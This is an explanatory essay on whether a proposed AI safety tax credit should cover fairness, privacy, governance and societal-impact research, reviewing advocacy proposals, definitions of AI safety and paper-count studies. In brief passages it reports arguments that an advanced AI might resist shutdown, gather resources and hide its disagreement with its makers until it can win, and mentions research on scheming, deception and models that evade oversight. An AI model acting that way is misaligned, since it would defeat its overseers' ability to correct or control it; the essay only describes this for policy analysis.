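# Whether Bias, Fairness and Societal-Impact Research Belongs in an AI Safety Tax Credit

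## What an AI safety tax credit is and why its scope is disputed

An AI safety tax credit would reduce an AI company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on safety research. Many governments already subsidise research through the tax system, and the United States gives extra relief for one neglected kind, the development of drugs for rare diseases. In 2025 and 2026 an American advocacy group and two American law professors proposed something similar for AI safety. Any such law needs a scope clause that says which research qualifies, and the proposals differ on what it should include. A narrow credit would cover research on severe or catastrophic risks, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with AI or the loss of human control over AI systems, and the technical methods that serve that research. A broad credit would also cover work on fairness, privacy, governance, social harm or the welfare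 of AI systems.

### Credits, deductions and qualifying expenditure

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, whereas a deduction reduces its taxable income. Suppose a profitable American company spends $100 million on research and pays the federal corporate rate of 21%. Deducting the $100 million saves it $21 million, while a 25% credit on the same spending saves it $25 million. American companies already have both kinds of relief, as Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains. Section 41 of the tax code provides a research credit, and section 174A, which Congress added in July 2025, lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years.

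A safety incentive could be a credit or a deduction. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines a deduction in which a company deducts a safety researcher's salary as usual, then deducts a further 50% of it. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, less than half of what a 25% credit would pay.

Qualifying expenditure is the spending that can legally be used to calculate a credit. For the existing American credit, Tax Stringer, a publication for accountants, lists wages, supplies, contract research (generally at 65% of its cost) and certain payments for time on shared computers. The last item is important to AI companies, which rent huge amounts of computing power. OpenAI wants the credit to cover these rentals. *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, an opinion column in Bloomberg Tax, agrees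 and argues that capacity a company reserves in someone else's data centre should count, as long as the Treasury can still stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves.

Rules of that sort determine which costs qualify, but the project must also fall within the credit's scope clause. An engineer's wages for measuring racial bias in a hiring tool, for example, are an eligible type of cost, but the employer can claim the safety credit for them only if the scope clause covers fairness work.

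A credit's advertised rate can also overstate its value. The American research credit offers companies 20% or 14%, depending on the method they choose, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* puts the effective average rate on additional research at about 8.2%. Much of the gap comes from rules meant to reward only increases in spending. In the Service's judgement, those rules have not worked, and the credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

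### The economic case for a subsidy

Economists justify research subsidies by the gap between what a project is worth to the company that pays for it and what it is worth to everyone. For example, a study of how to detect deception by AI models might cost a developer $10 million. The developer expects $8 million in benefits from fewer failures and more trusting customers, and other companies and the public would gain another $6 million. The total benefit of $14 million exceeds the cost, but the developer would lose $2 million, so it doesn't fund the study. A 25% tax credit would lower the developer's cost to $7.5 million, making the study worth funding.

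The credit would have made no difference if the developer had expected $12 million of benefit for itself. It would have paid for the study anyway, and the $2.5 million of public money would have funded no extra research. If it had expected only $3 million, the credit would have been too small to make the study worth funding. In this simple model, a 25% credit changes the decision only when the company's own benefit is between 75% and 100% of the cost. Economists call the share of subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy "additionality".

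Outsiders benefit in two ways: they can use the resulting knowledge without paying for it, and they are spared some of the harm a company causes to others, known as an external cost. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that a company that shares a safety breakthrough pays to develop it while its competitors adopt it for free. Competition can worsen both this free-riding and the harm to others. In the economic model in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rival developers neglect safety to move faster. Giving developers more resources may improve safety in some markets, especially those with few competitors, which lends some support to a subsidy in those markets.

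The argument applies to ordinary harms as well as catastrophes. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants imposes an external cost, and so does a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The two harms differ in size, in how far existing law makes the company pay for them, and in how much research could reduce them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) concludes that because AI's external harms differ in nuanced ways, lawmakers must match each tax instrument to a specific harm. If this is right, the general case for subsidising safety cannot settle what the credit should cover, and each kind of research needs its own justification.

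### The broad proposal

The tech advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its plan in March 2025. Axios reported on 6 March that the group would press Republicans to put the credit into that year's budget reconciliation package, a kind of tax and spending bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the two-page memo behind the campaign, proposes a 25% credit for "AI security research and responsible development". The scope has eight areas:

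| Area | Work that would qualify |
|---|---|
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management practices |
| AI security | Protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms |
| Bias and fairness | Methods for finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes |
| AI alignment | Ways of making AI systems conform to human values |
| Transparency | Methods for interpreting and explaining what AI systems do |
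| Data privacy | Methods that protect personal data |
| Human-AI collaboration | Research on how people and AI systems work together |

To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on these areas than it did the previous year and publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It would also have to maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer commits to safeguards that get stronger as its models become more capable. The memo requires this policy to include strategies for reducing bias, so a company that claimed the credit for alignment research alone would still have to publish something about fairness. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, and the credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

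In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the plan, Haykel calls the approach to scope "expansive" and rewords the entry on bias. He justifies the credit with the externality argument that safety research benefits the public without necessarily profiting the developer. For loss-making companies, which have no tax to reduce, he suggests a credit that the government pays out in cash or that the company can transfer or trade. His worked example mistakenly treats the credit as tax-exempt income, which would make it a deduction.

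The evidence of neglect in both documents comes from work on the risks of advanced AI. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team that would study severe risks, then disbanded the team within a year. In 2024 its Preparedness Team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, reportedly rushed its evaluation of GPT-4o to meet the launch schedule. Neither document offers a comparable example of a company neglecting fairness or privacy research, so the case for including those areas rests only on the general argument.

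ARI also measures the required increase across all eight areas together. A company that cuts alignment research from $30 million to $20 million but raises privacy spending from $10 million to $25 million would qualify, because its total rises from $40 million to $45 million. Since the eight areas count equally, the company can choose among them, and it will tend to prefer whatever best serves its business.

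### The proposal for a dedicated safety credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), an article in the *SMU Law Review*, start from an imbalance in spending. By their account, AI labs put "tens to hundreds of times more" into capability than into safety, because the labs keep the rewards of power while society carries the gravest risks. They name those risks as systemic failures, malicious exploitation and loss of human control. Since American politicians fear that regulation would hand the lead to China, the article turns to the tax code and proposes three measures:

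- a credit for AI safety research
- incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products
- a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work

*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, an earlier version of the proposal by Eyal and Arbel (2025), also included escalating tax penalties for companies that broke safety standards.

The fullest account of what should qualify concerns that earlier version. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, reports that the incentives would apply to verifiable safety spending, such as alignment research, tests of robustness against attack, methods for interpreting AI decisions, and training staff in secure design. Its authors accept that nobody can yet measure safety spending precisely. They would start with broad categories that an official can check, and refine them as the field matures.

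The four examples do not include fairness, privacy or governance, but they are not a definition, and Narotzki also counts "unintended biases" among the risks that society bears. An automatically generated summary of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* on Arbel's website lists bias mitigation and data protection under the consumer incentive, as things a product might need to win a safety certificate. If the summary is accurate, *Tax Levers* proposes rewarding fairness in the finished product without necessarily subsidising research on it. Lawmakers could reward fairness in products this way whatever scope they chose for the research credit.

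The model for the credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel stresses that drug companies already had money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. He sees the same problem in AI, and says that OpenAI's superalignment team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%.

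The precedent is weaker than it looks. The 1983 act also gave successful companies seven years of market exclusivity, so its results cannot all be attributed to the credit. A white paper from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, finds that targeted research credits appear to raise research spending but do not significantly increase innovation. Safety research also has no endpoint equivalent to a regulator's approval of a drug.

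Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a credit is that safety research is hard to tell apart from ordinary work on capabilities. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more able, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. He and Eyal-Cohen propose audits and formal attestation in response. Arbel adds that labs already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into them would make no economic sense. This argument answers the fear of diversion fairly well, but it is weaker against relabelling, in which a company describes existing or ordinary spending as qualifying research. Relabelling requires only paperwork, and it is profitable whenever the credit is worth more than the cost of making the claim.

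### The legislative position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no tax credit for AI safety research in force anywhere, and no bill to create one. State legislatures handle so many AI bills that a clause creating one could have escaped notice. The reconciliation law of July 2025, which ARI had hoped would include its proposed credit, made research costs immediately deductible but left the credit out.

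Lawmakers have come closer to an AI safety tax credit with credits for other purposes. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a federal bill, would refund 30% of what a business spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to BillTrack50's summary. A table of federal AI proposals from the American Action Forum, a policy institute, includes a 50% credit for training employees in cybersecurity. South Korea's tax law favours "national strategic technologies", and AI is now one of them. In 2025, the country's Ministry of Economy and Finance drafted rules that reflect this addition and extend the favourable treatment to data centres providing AI services.

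Congress has moved towards direct regulation. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three serious federal proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They do not mention a tax credit. As recently as April, Arbel recommended incentives partly because he saw little political appetite for mandates. None of the bills has passed, but supporters of a credit may now have to justify it as a complement to regulation as well as a substitute.

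### The work in dispute

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, through accident or misuse, and much of it deals with the most capable models. AI ethics research studies harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. The fields overlap, and companies often present the products of both together. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can also use privacy tools, bias controls, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques to influence the law. This criticism applies to technical safety work as much as to ethics, so it favors neither a narrow nor a broad credit.

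The dispute concerns five kinds of work. A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently, and by how much. For example, an auditor might compare how often a hiring tool rejects equally qualified men and women. Privacy researchers look for ways to build and use AI without exposing personal data, for instance by training a model on information that never leaves people's phones.

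Governance research is about who should make decisions about AI, under what rules and with what checks. It covers a company's procedures for releasing a model as well as laws and international agreements. Societal-impact research, which includes studies of social harm, is about the effects of AI on people, institutions and the economy once it is in use. A typical project might test whether heavy chatbot use makes lonely people lonelier.

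Model welfare is the newest and strangest of the five areas. Researchers ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what companies should do if that is possible. Even ARI's list has no entry for model welfare or for social harm as such, although an official who read the list generously might count some studies of chatbot users under human-AI collaboration.

A privacy project may protect millions of people or merely help a company sell to hospitals. Four questions are therefore a better guide than labels to which research deserves public money.

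1. Does the work reduce a harm the company does not pay for? If customers, courts or regulators already make the company bear the cost, it has its own reasons to act and the case for a subsidy shrinks.

2. Would the company do it anyway? Research can bring large public benefits and still be a poor use of a credit, because a company that needs the results to sell its product or obey the law will pay for them regardless.

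3. Do its methods also help against catastrophic risk? A technique for finding out why a model rejects certain loan applicants might also help to show whether a model is hiding its aims. Work of that kind could qualify even under a narrow credit, whatever its original purpose.

4. Can a tax authority recognise it? An inspector can confirm that a company paid an engineer. To judge whether the engineer spent the year on safety research or on routine product testing takes technical knowledge that, as Narotzki notes, tax authorities may lack.

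## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety over what counts as safety

The simplest scope clause would give the credit to "AI safety research" without defining it. That would leave the hardest question to the tax authority, because researchers disagree about what the phrase covers. Some use it for any work that reduces harm from AI, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Others reserve it for work on disasters that could kill millions of people or end human control over AI. Supporters of a broad credit and of a narrow one can both borrow arguments from this dispute, but those arguments were about how to organise a research field, and some don't apply well to a tax credit.

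### How the word came to be contested

Engineers defined safety long before AI researchers needed to. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the usual engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Brakes that fail on wet roads are unsafe by this definition. Software that rejects loan applicants because of their race is unjust and probably illegal, but safety engineers would traditionally have considered it a side issue at most.

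Fearnley and Habli argue that people who work on AI have since stretched the word "safety" to cover human extinction, systemic injustice such as discrimination and damage to democracy, and milder harms such as the anxiety that a chatbot or social media feed can cause. They take no position on whether this stretching is good overall. If they are right, neither side in the present dispute can claim the original meaning. People in AI ethics also don't all favor a broad definition. After an international summit on AI safety in 2023, John Tasioulas, the director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

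The researchers most worried about extinction helped broaden the meaning of "AI safety" themselves. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, says that they adopted the term around 2015 to make their concerns respectable. It grouped human extinction with ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The tactic worked so well that they later needed a new term, "AI existential safety", for their original concern.

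*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used the new term "existential safety" and listed research directions for preventing human extinction. According to the paper, no known technical research agenda discussed the prospect of extinction at length. The paper also says that most work relevant to existential safety is relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics, and it presents this overlap as a welcome basis for collaboration.

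In the spring of 2023, two open letters about the risk of extinction attracted huge publicity, and many people in AI ethics objected that speculation about the future was drawing attention away from harms that were already happening. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) attributes the hostility between the two camps to competition for attention and resources. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

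Häggström reports two early attempts to test whether publicity for one field hurts the other. One tracked several indicators of interest in AI ethics after the 2023 letters and found that attention and resources grew substantially during the rest of the year. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. He considers neither conclusive. Both also concern public attention, which can grow for both fields at once, but if a tax credit has a fixed budget, more money for one field leaves less for the other.

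*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that opinion about AI is too varied to divide into two camps. That is surely true of individual researchers. But a statute has to include or exclude each kind of work, so its drafters must still decide what counts as safety.

### Three definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, set out the options most carefully. They are philosophers, and they compare three ideas of what makes a research project part of AI safety:

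- **The harm definition.** A project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The kind of harm makes no difference.
- **The catastrophe definition.** AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this idea is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself, and they find it in the mission statements of several organisations.
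- **The engineering definition.** AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs if it applies that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

These definitions disagree about real projects, including some that everyone in the field would regard as central to it.

| Project | Harm definition | Catastrophe definition | Engineering definition |
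|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring racial bias in a hiring tool | Included | Excluded | Depends on the method |
| Making today's models resist manipulated inputs | Included | Only if it would help with future catastrophic risks | Included |
| Analysing whether advanced AI would tend to seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Designing a licence for models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Included | Included, if the aim is to prevent catastrophe | Excluded |
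| Exploring how AI could enable new forms of political representation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The last row matters for the broad credit because Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much worthwhile research on AI and society has little to do with reducing harm. Their examples include questions about who may legitimately hold power, transparency as a value in itself, and justice for people whom an AI system has already wronged. They also leave open whether all fairness research counts as safety research, since scholars dispute whether fairness can be measured and improved in the way that harm can be reduced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's eight areas include research on how people and AI systems work together, much of which aims at productivity. Even a lawmaker who adopted the broadest of the three definitions of safety would therefore have to exclude some of the research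 that the broadest proposal covers.

### The argument for the harm definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what holds the field together and whether it would help to reduce harm.

On the first test, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers study how to make a model resist attack, train it on human preferences, and work out what is happening inside it. None of these problems is specific to catastrophic risk. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces instructions for making a bomb: its training data contained such material. Some of the catastrophes that safety researchers fear are also larger versions of familiar problems. Scholars of misinformation already study how AI can damage democratic debate, and some safety researchers fear that the same process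 could end in permanent tyranny. A definition based on catastrophe separates these related problems. The engineering definition is no better, because it leaves out the theoretical arguments that persuaded many people to take advanced AI seriously.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community with the harm definition ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and consults whichever experts know most about preventing it. The other two rank projects the same way, but the catastrophe community first discards work on present or smaller harms, and the engineering community first discards anything that doesn't look like engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these two communities would prevent less harm than the first.

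They also object to the catastrophe definition on practical grounds. If two teams run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only one writes that its results will help to control future systems, only that team has done "safety research" under that definition. The definition therefore rewards researchers who already accept a certain view of the future and know how to write for others who share it.

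One worry is that work on catastrophic risk would lose its priority in a field that admitted everything. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, since a community that ranks projects by merit would still put this work first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case the community should prefer something else.

The reply holds only if the ranking is good. Nobody can measure how much a given study reduces the chance of an event that has never happened, while the effect of a fairness study may show up within months. People who compare the two kinds of study case by case may favour the kind they can measure. A rule that reserves some effort for work whose effects can't be measured could do better than open competition, even though it discards some good projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that research on existing systems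 is much easier to assess, but they count this in favour of their own definition.

### Whether the argument carries over to tax

A flat-rate credit has no ranking at all. The government pays the same share of every qualifying dollar, and the company decides where the dollars go. An invented example shows what happens to the philosophers' reply in that setting. A developer is considering two projects that would cost $10 million each:

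| Project | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that finds bias in its hiring software | $8 million | $4 million |
| A study of how to stay in control of models that evade oversight | $3 million | $50 million |

A funder who ranked the projects by merit would choose the control study. A broad 25% credit cuts the cost of each to $7.5 million, so the developer builds only the bias tool. The public gains, since the tool is worth $12 million in total and would not otherwise exist. But the developer's interests determined which project received the credit, and the much better project is still unfunded. With different figures the credit might have paid for the control study, but in either case no one compares the two projects' value to the public.

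The example doesn't prove that the credit should be narrow, since a narrow credit at 25% would have done worse by funding neither project. The control study would be worthwhile for the developer only at a rate above 70%. A government could hardly afford that rate for everything on a broad list, though it might for a short one. The best argument for a narrow credit is therefore that it allows a higher rate for work that companies have little reason to do on their own. This argument works only if the narrow category contains such work, and some research on controlling AI also helps companies sell AI products.

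Widening an uncapped credit to include fairness work also takes no money directly from catastrophic-risk research. A company that spends $20 million on alignment gets the same credit for that spending whether or not fairness work qualifies. The two fields compete if Congress caps the total credit, if companies have too few skilled researchers for both, or if the law rewards growth in combined spending, as ARI's plan does.

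Other parts of the argument apply fairly well to a tax credit. The complaint about the two teams becomes a complaint about relabelling. If a credit depends on a connection to catastrophe, companies will learn to assert one, because adding a sentence about future systems takes almost no effort. But the harm definition has the same weakness on a larger scale. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes harms fewer people, so a company could present almost any improvement in quality as harm reduction. An inspector would have to allow or refuse each claim, including borderline ones that a philosopher could leave unresolved.

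Harding and Kirk-Giannini's concern about disciplines is the one that applies least to a tax credit. They care about definitions because a field's boundaries affect which papers researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult, whereas a tax credit mainly changes prices. The Orphan Drug Act's credit for rare diseases did not imply that other drugs fall outside medicine. Similarly, Congress could accept that fairness research is safety research and still decline to subsidise it, because other laws already give companies reason to do it or because the money would achieve more elsewhere. The credit's name might matter more than its scope. A statute called the "AI Safety Research Credit" that excluded fairness would lend official support to one side's vocabulary, which Congress could avoid by naming the credit after catastrophic risk.

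### The case for a narrow meaning

People who want to reserve the word "safety" for extreme risks usually begin by arguing that those risks are more severe. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, has said that digital intelligence overtaking humans is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he added that those harms also need urgent attention. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, has argued that all other issues cease to matter once humanity is extinct.

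Häggström lays out the reasoning behind such statements. A machine far better than people at the things that matter for gaining power is possible and may be built soon. Unless its developers take great care, its goals may differ from human ones, since intelligence does not imply any particular values. Whatever its goals, it will be more likely to achieve them if it stays switched on, gains resources and hides any disagreement with its makers until it is strong enough to win. He grants that this is not proof, but claims that the argument has survived more than a decade of criticism and that ignoring it would be foolish.

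Some critics reject the premise that AI poses an existential risk. Häggström quotes one of them, Meredith Whittaker, calling it a "ghost story". If they are right, a narrow credit would waste money. For anyone who takes the risk seriously, its severity is a strong reason to spend on reducing it, but doesn't by itself show that companies need a subsidy to do the research.

The second consideration is neglect. In 2020, *ARCHES* said that technical research agendas barely discussed extinction. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have since made a similar complaint, based on their estimate of how little labs spend on safety. The number of safety papers has grown greatly since 2020, as the figures below show, so the old evidence of neglect no longer describes the field as a whole, though it may still describe some topics within it.

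Researchers who fear extinction also want a term for that specific fear, and they have watched a succession of terms lose precision. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an extreme version of the narrow meaning. It calls an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The deliberately grim definition shows how differently someone worried about such outcomes and someone worried about biased loan decisions use the word.

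An imprecise definition of safety would cost money in a tax credit. If filters for offensive language and studies of how to contain a dangerous model earn the same credit, a company can increase its claimed safety spending every year without spending anything on containment. Yet the starkest definition would be useless in a statute, because no auditor can verify a 50% chance of a billion deaths. A narrow credit needs a term specific enough to exclude routine product work and concrete enough for an official to apply.

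### The charge that a narrow definition decides whose harm counts

The most pointed objection from the ethics side is that whoever sets the scope of AI safety decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Silva and Oduro (2026) make this argument in *Whose Safety?*, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he stood for all of humanity. On this view, when safety researchers speak of protecting humanity, they have in mind the disasters that would reach people like him.

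The harms they have in mind are well documented. Researchers have found facial analysis software that makes more errors on some combinations of race and gender, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and language models that judge people by their dialect. No single decision of this kind is a catastrophe, but Silva and Oduro argue that such decisions add up across medicine, hiring and policing, and that the total is catastrophic for the people affected.

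Roytburg and Miller, whose study comes up below, use the term "distraction argument" for a related complaint that if society always deals with the largest imaginable risk first, it postpones justice for people whom AI is harming now until someone has solved a problem that may never arise. On the other side, they describe engineers' complaint that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" often give them nothing definite to build. The engineers' complaint bears directly on a tax credit, since a company can claim only for identifiable work.

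Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, offer a milder and more practical version of the objection. They warn that tying safety to existential risk may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extreme predictions against safety measures in general.

The charge about whose harm counts is strongest against a law that defines catastrophe by the number of deaths in a single event. Under such a law, a company could claim the credit for research on an attack that kills a thousand people at once, but not for research on a medical system whose errors kill a thousand people over five years. Lawmakers should make that choice about values openly. The charge is weaker as a claim about motive. An engineered pandemic would kill people of every race, and probably more of those with poor access to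 health care. Someone can give priority to preventing one without thinking that other people's suffering matters less.

### What the counts of published papers show

Three recent studies have tried to measure the divide, and they suggest that the people are further apart than the problems they work on.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examines how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations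 were between researchers in the same category.

They also measured how easily a chain of co-authors connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Within five links, 16.9% of such pairs are connected, modestly below the 21.5% found when the field labels are shuffled at random. Their most quoted result is that about 5% of the network carries more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure is still 86.4% with shuffled labels. Nearly all of this concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors. And 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists across their papers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two communities are closed to each other.

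In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of the research instead. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers drawn from their earlier review and from the work of 35 organisations and various individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and of remedy. Some concerns belonged almost entirely to one field. For example, only ethics researchers paid much attention to people's ability to challenge an automated decision, and only safety researchers focused much on AI systems that might improve themselves.

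But the two fields overlap heavily. Both worry that nobody understands how models reach their outputs, that the standard tests are unreliable, that governance is inadequate, and that people will misuse the technology. Both try to teach human values to machines, test models by attacking them, and look inside them for explanations. They often differ more in purpose than in technique. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that someone can be held accountable for a failure, whereas safety researchers tend to want them to prevent the failure.

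This is good evidence for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that the same methods serve both ends. It also means a credit for particular methods would cover some ethics research, whatever the credit's drafters intended. But the study sorted papers into fields by where they came from, mostly conferences on one side and laboratories on the other, so some of the contrast between the fields may reflect the habits of those places.

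Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a pattern they call "compartmentalised coexistence", in which the two communities share a platform and list their priorities side by side but never discuss how these fit together. ARI's list of eight areas looks very much like this. It has separate entries for bias and alignment, with no indication of which matters more or what a company should do when one project serves both.

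Silva and Oduro gathered 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and, rather than searching by keyword, had language models classify each one by its title and abstract. They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general reliability in a separate class. A second, more detailed pass kept only papers with safety or ethics as a main goal, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

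Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total and reached 1,213 in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in the period. Ethics research did not shrink at these conferences as safety research grew, which is consistent with Häggström's doubt that one field grows at the other's expense. The number of papers also does not support limiting the credit to safety on the ground that academics ignore the subject.

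The study also partly supports the charge about whose harm counts. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some of this follows from the classification instructions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem and offer a separate check. Among 254 papers that focus on race, regardless of class, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. The difference in vocabulary is therefore real, but it does not establish that safety researchers care only about some victims, since 37% of safety abstracts mention no harm of any kind, and many of those are about how models work.

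That 37% makes a scope clause that depends on purpose harder to apply. An inspector deciding whether a project aimed to prevent catastrophe or to reduce harm in general would often find no answer in the researchers' summary.

In an appendix to the study, Silva and Oduro compare their labels for 4,317 papers with those Roytburg and Miller had already assigned. Working from the same abstracts, Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled ethics, but to only 27% of those they had labelled safety. Most of the other safety papers went into reliability or general machine learning. The teams disagreed mainly because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and related work as safety. On this evidence, safety is a less precise category than fairness, although defenders of a narrow credit often assume the opposite.

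### How little published safety research is about catastrophe

A narrow credit could exclude most safety research, judging by Silva and Oduro's study. They gave each of the 2,182 safety papers a single main topic. Fourteen papers were on scheming and deception by AI systems, eleven on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, two on control (preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it works against its developers), and one on biological risk. Together, these 28 papers made up 1.3% of the total. Nearly three-quarters of the rest were on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

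The 2025 review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered 383 safety papers, the largest group of which dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. The review's search had picked up any AI paper with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords, which would have brought in a lot of ordinary engineering. Silva and Oduro tried to filter that out and still found very little work directly about catastrophe.

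The 28 papers are those that a reader could recognise as catastrophic-risk research from their main topic alone, so treating them as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk goes too far. A paper on detecting lies by examining a model's internal workings might count under interpretability, although its purpose is to catch a deceptive AI. Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors has its own category of 113 papers, and many people work on that problem because they fear losing control.

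Tax officials may read the law literally. If it covered only "research on catastrophic risks from AI", they could refuse most published safety research, including the kinds that people worried about catastrophe value most. To support that research, a narrow credit has to cover the technical methods that serve catastrophic-risk research as well as research on the catastrophes themselves. It will then also pay for some work whose main use is to make ordinary products fairer or more reliable, because the methods are often the same. The practical difference between a narrow and a broad credit is therefore smaller than the dispute between the two communities suggests. It is greatest for work that shares no methods with catastrophic-risk research, such as interviews with people whom an algorithm has turned down for a loan.

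All of these figures are seriously limited for tax purposes because they cover only publications, mostly at academic conferences. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and companies' own reports. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, journals and industry reports, and their data end before two of the largest conferences of 2025. Yet much of the research that a credit would subsidise happens inside companies, which may release it as a technical report or never publish it. Work on biological weapons is especially likely to stay private, so a single conference paper on the subject is weak evidence of how much companies do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did include material from laboratories, but they chose which laboratories to search. Counting papers is also a poor way to measure spending, because a study that needed months on thousands of processors counts the same as one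 that a student finished on a laptop. The Treasury therefore cannot use these counts to work out what share of a credit would go to each kind of research.

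## Fairness auditing and privacy research

Fairness and privacy research looks more like engineering than most AI ethics work does. Its researchers publish formulas, write software and measure results, and some use the same techniques as researchers who study catastrophic risk. But discrimination and privacy laws already require companies to do part of this work, and a credit for that part may change very little.

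### How a fairness audit works

A basic audit has four steps:

1. Choose the groups to compare, such as men and women.
2. Choose the outcome, such as an invitation to interview.
3. Choose a metric, which is the number that will show whether the groups fare equally.
4. Collect the system's decisions, either from real records or by feeding it matched inputs that differ only in the group, and compare the results.

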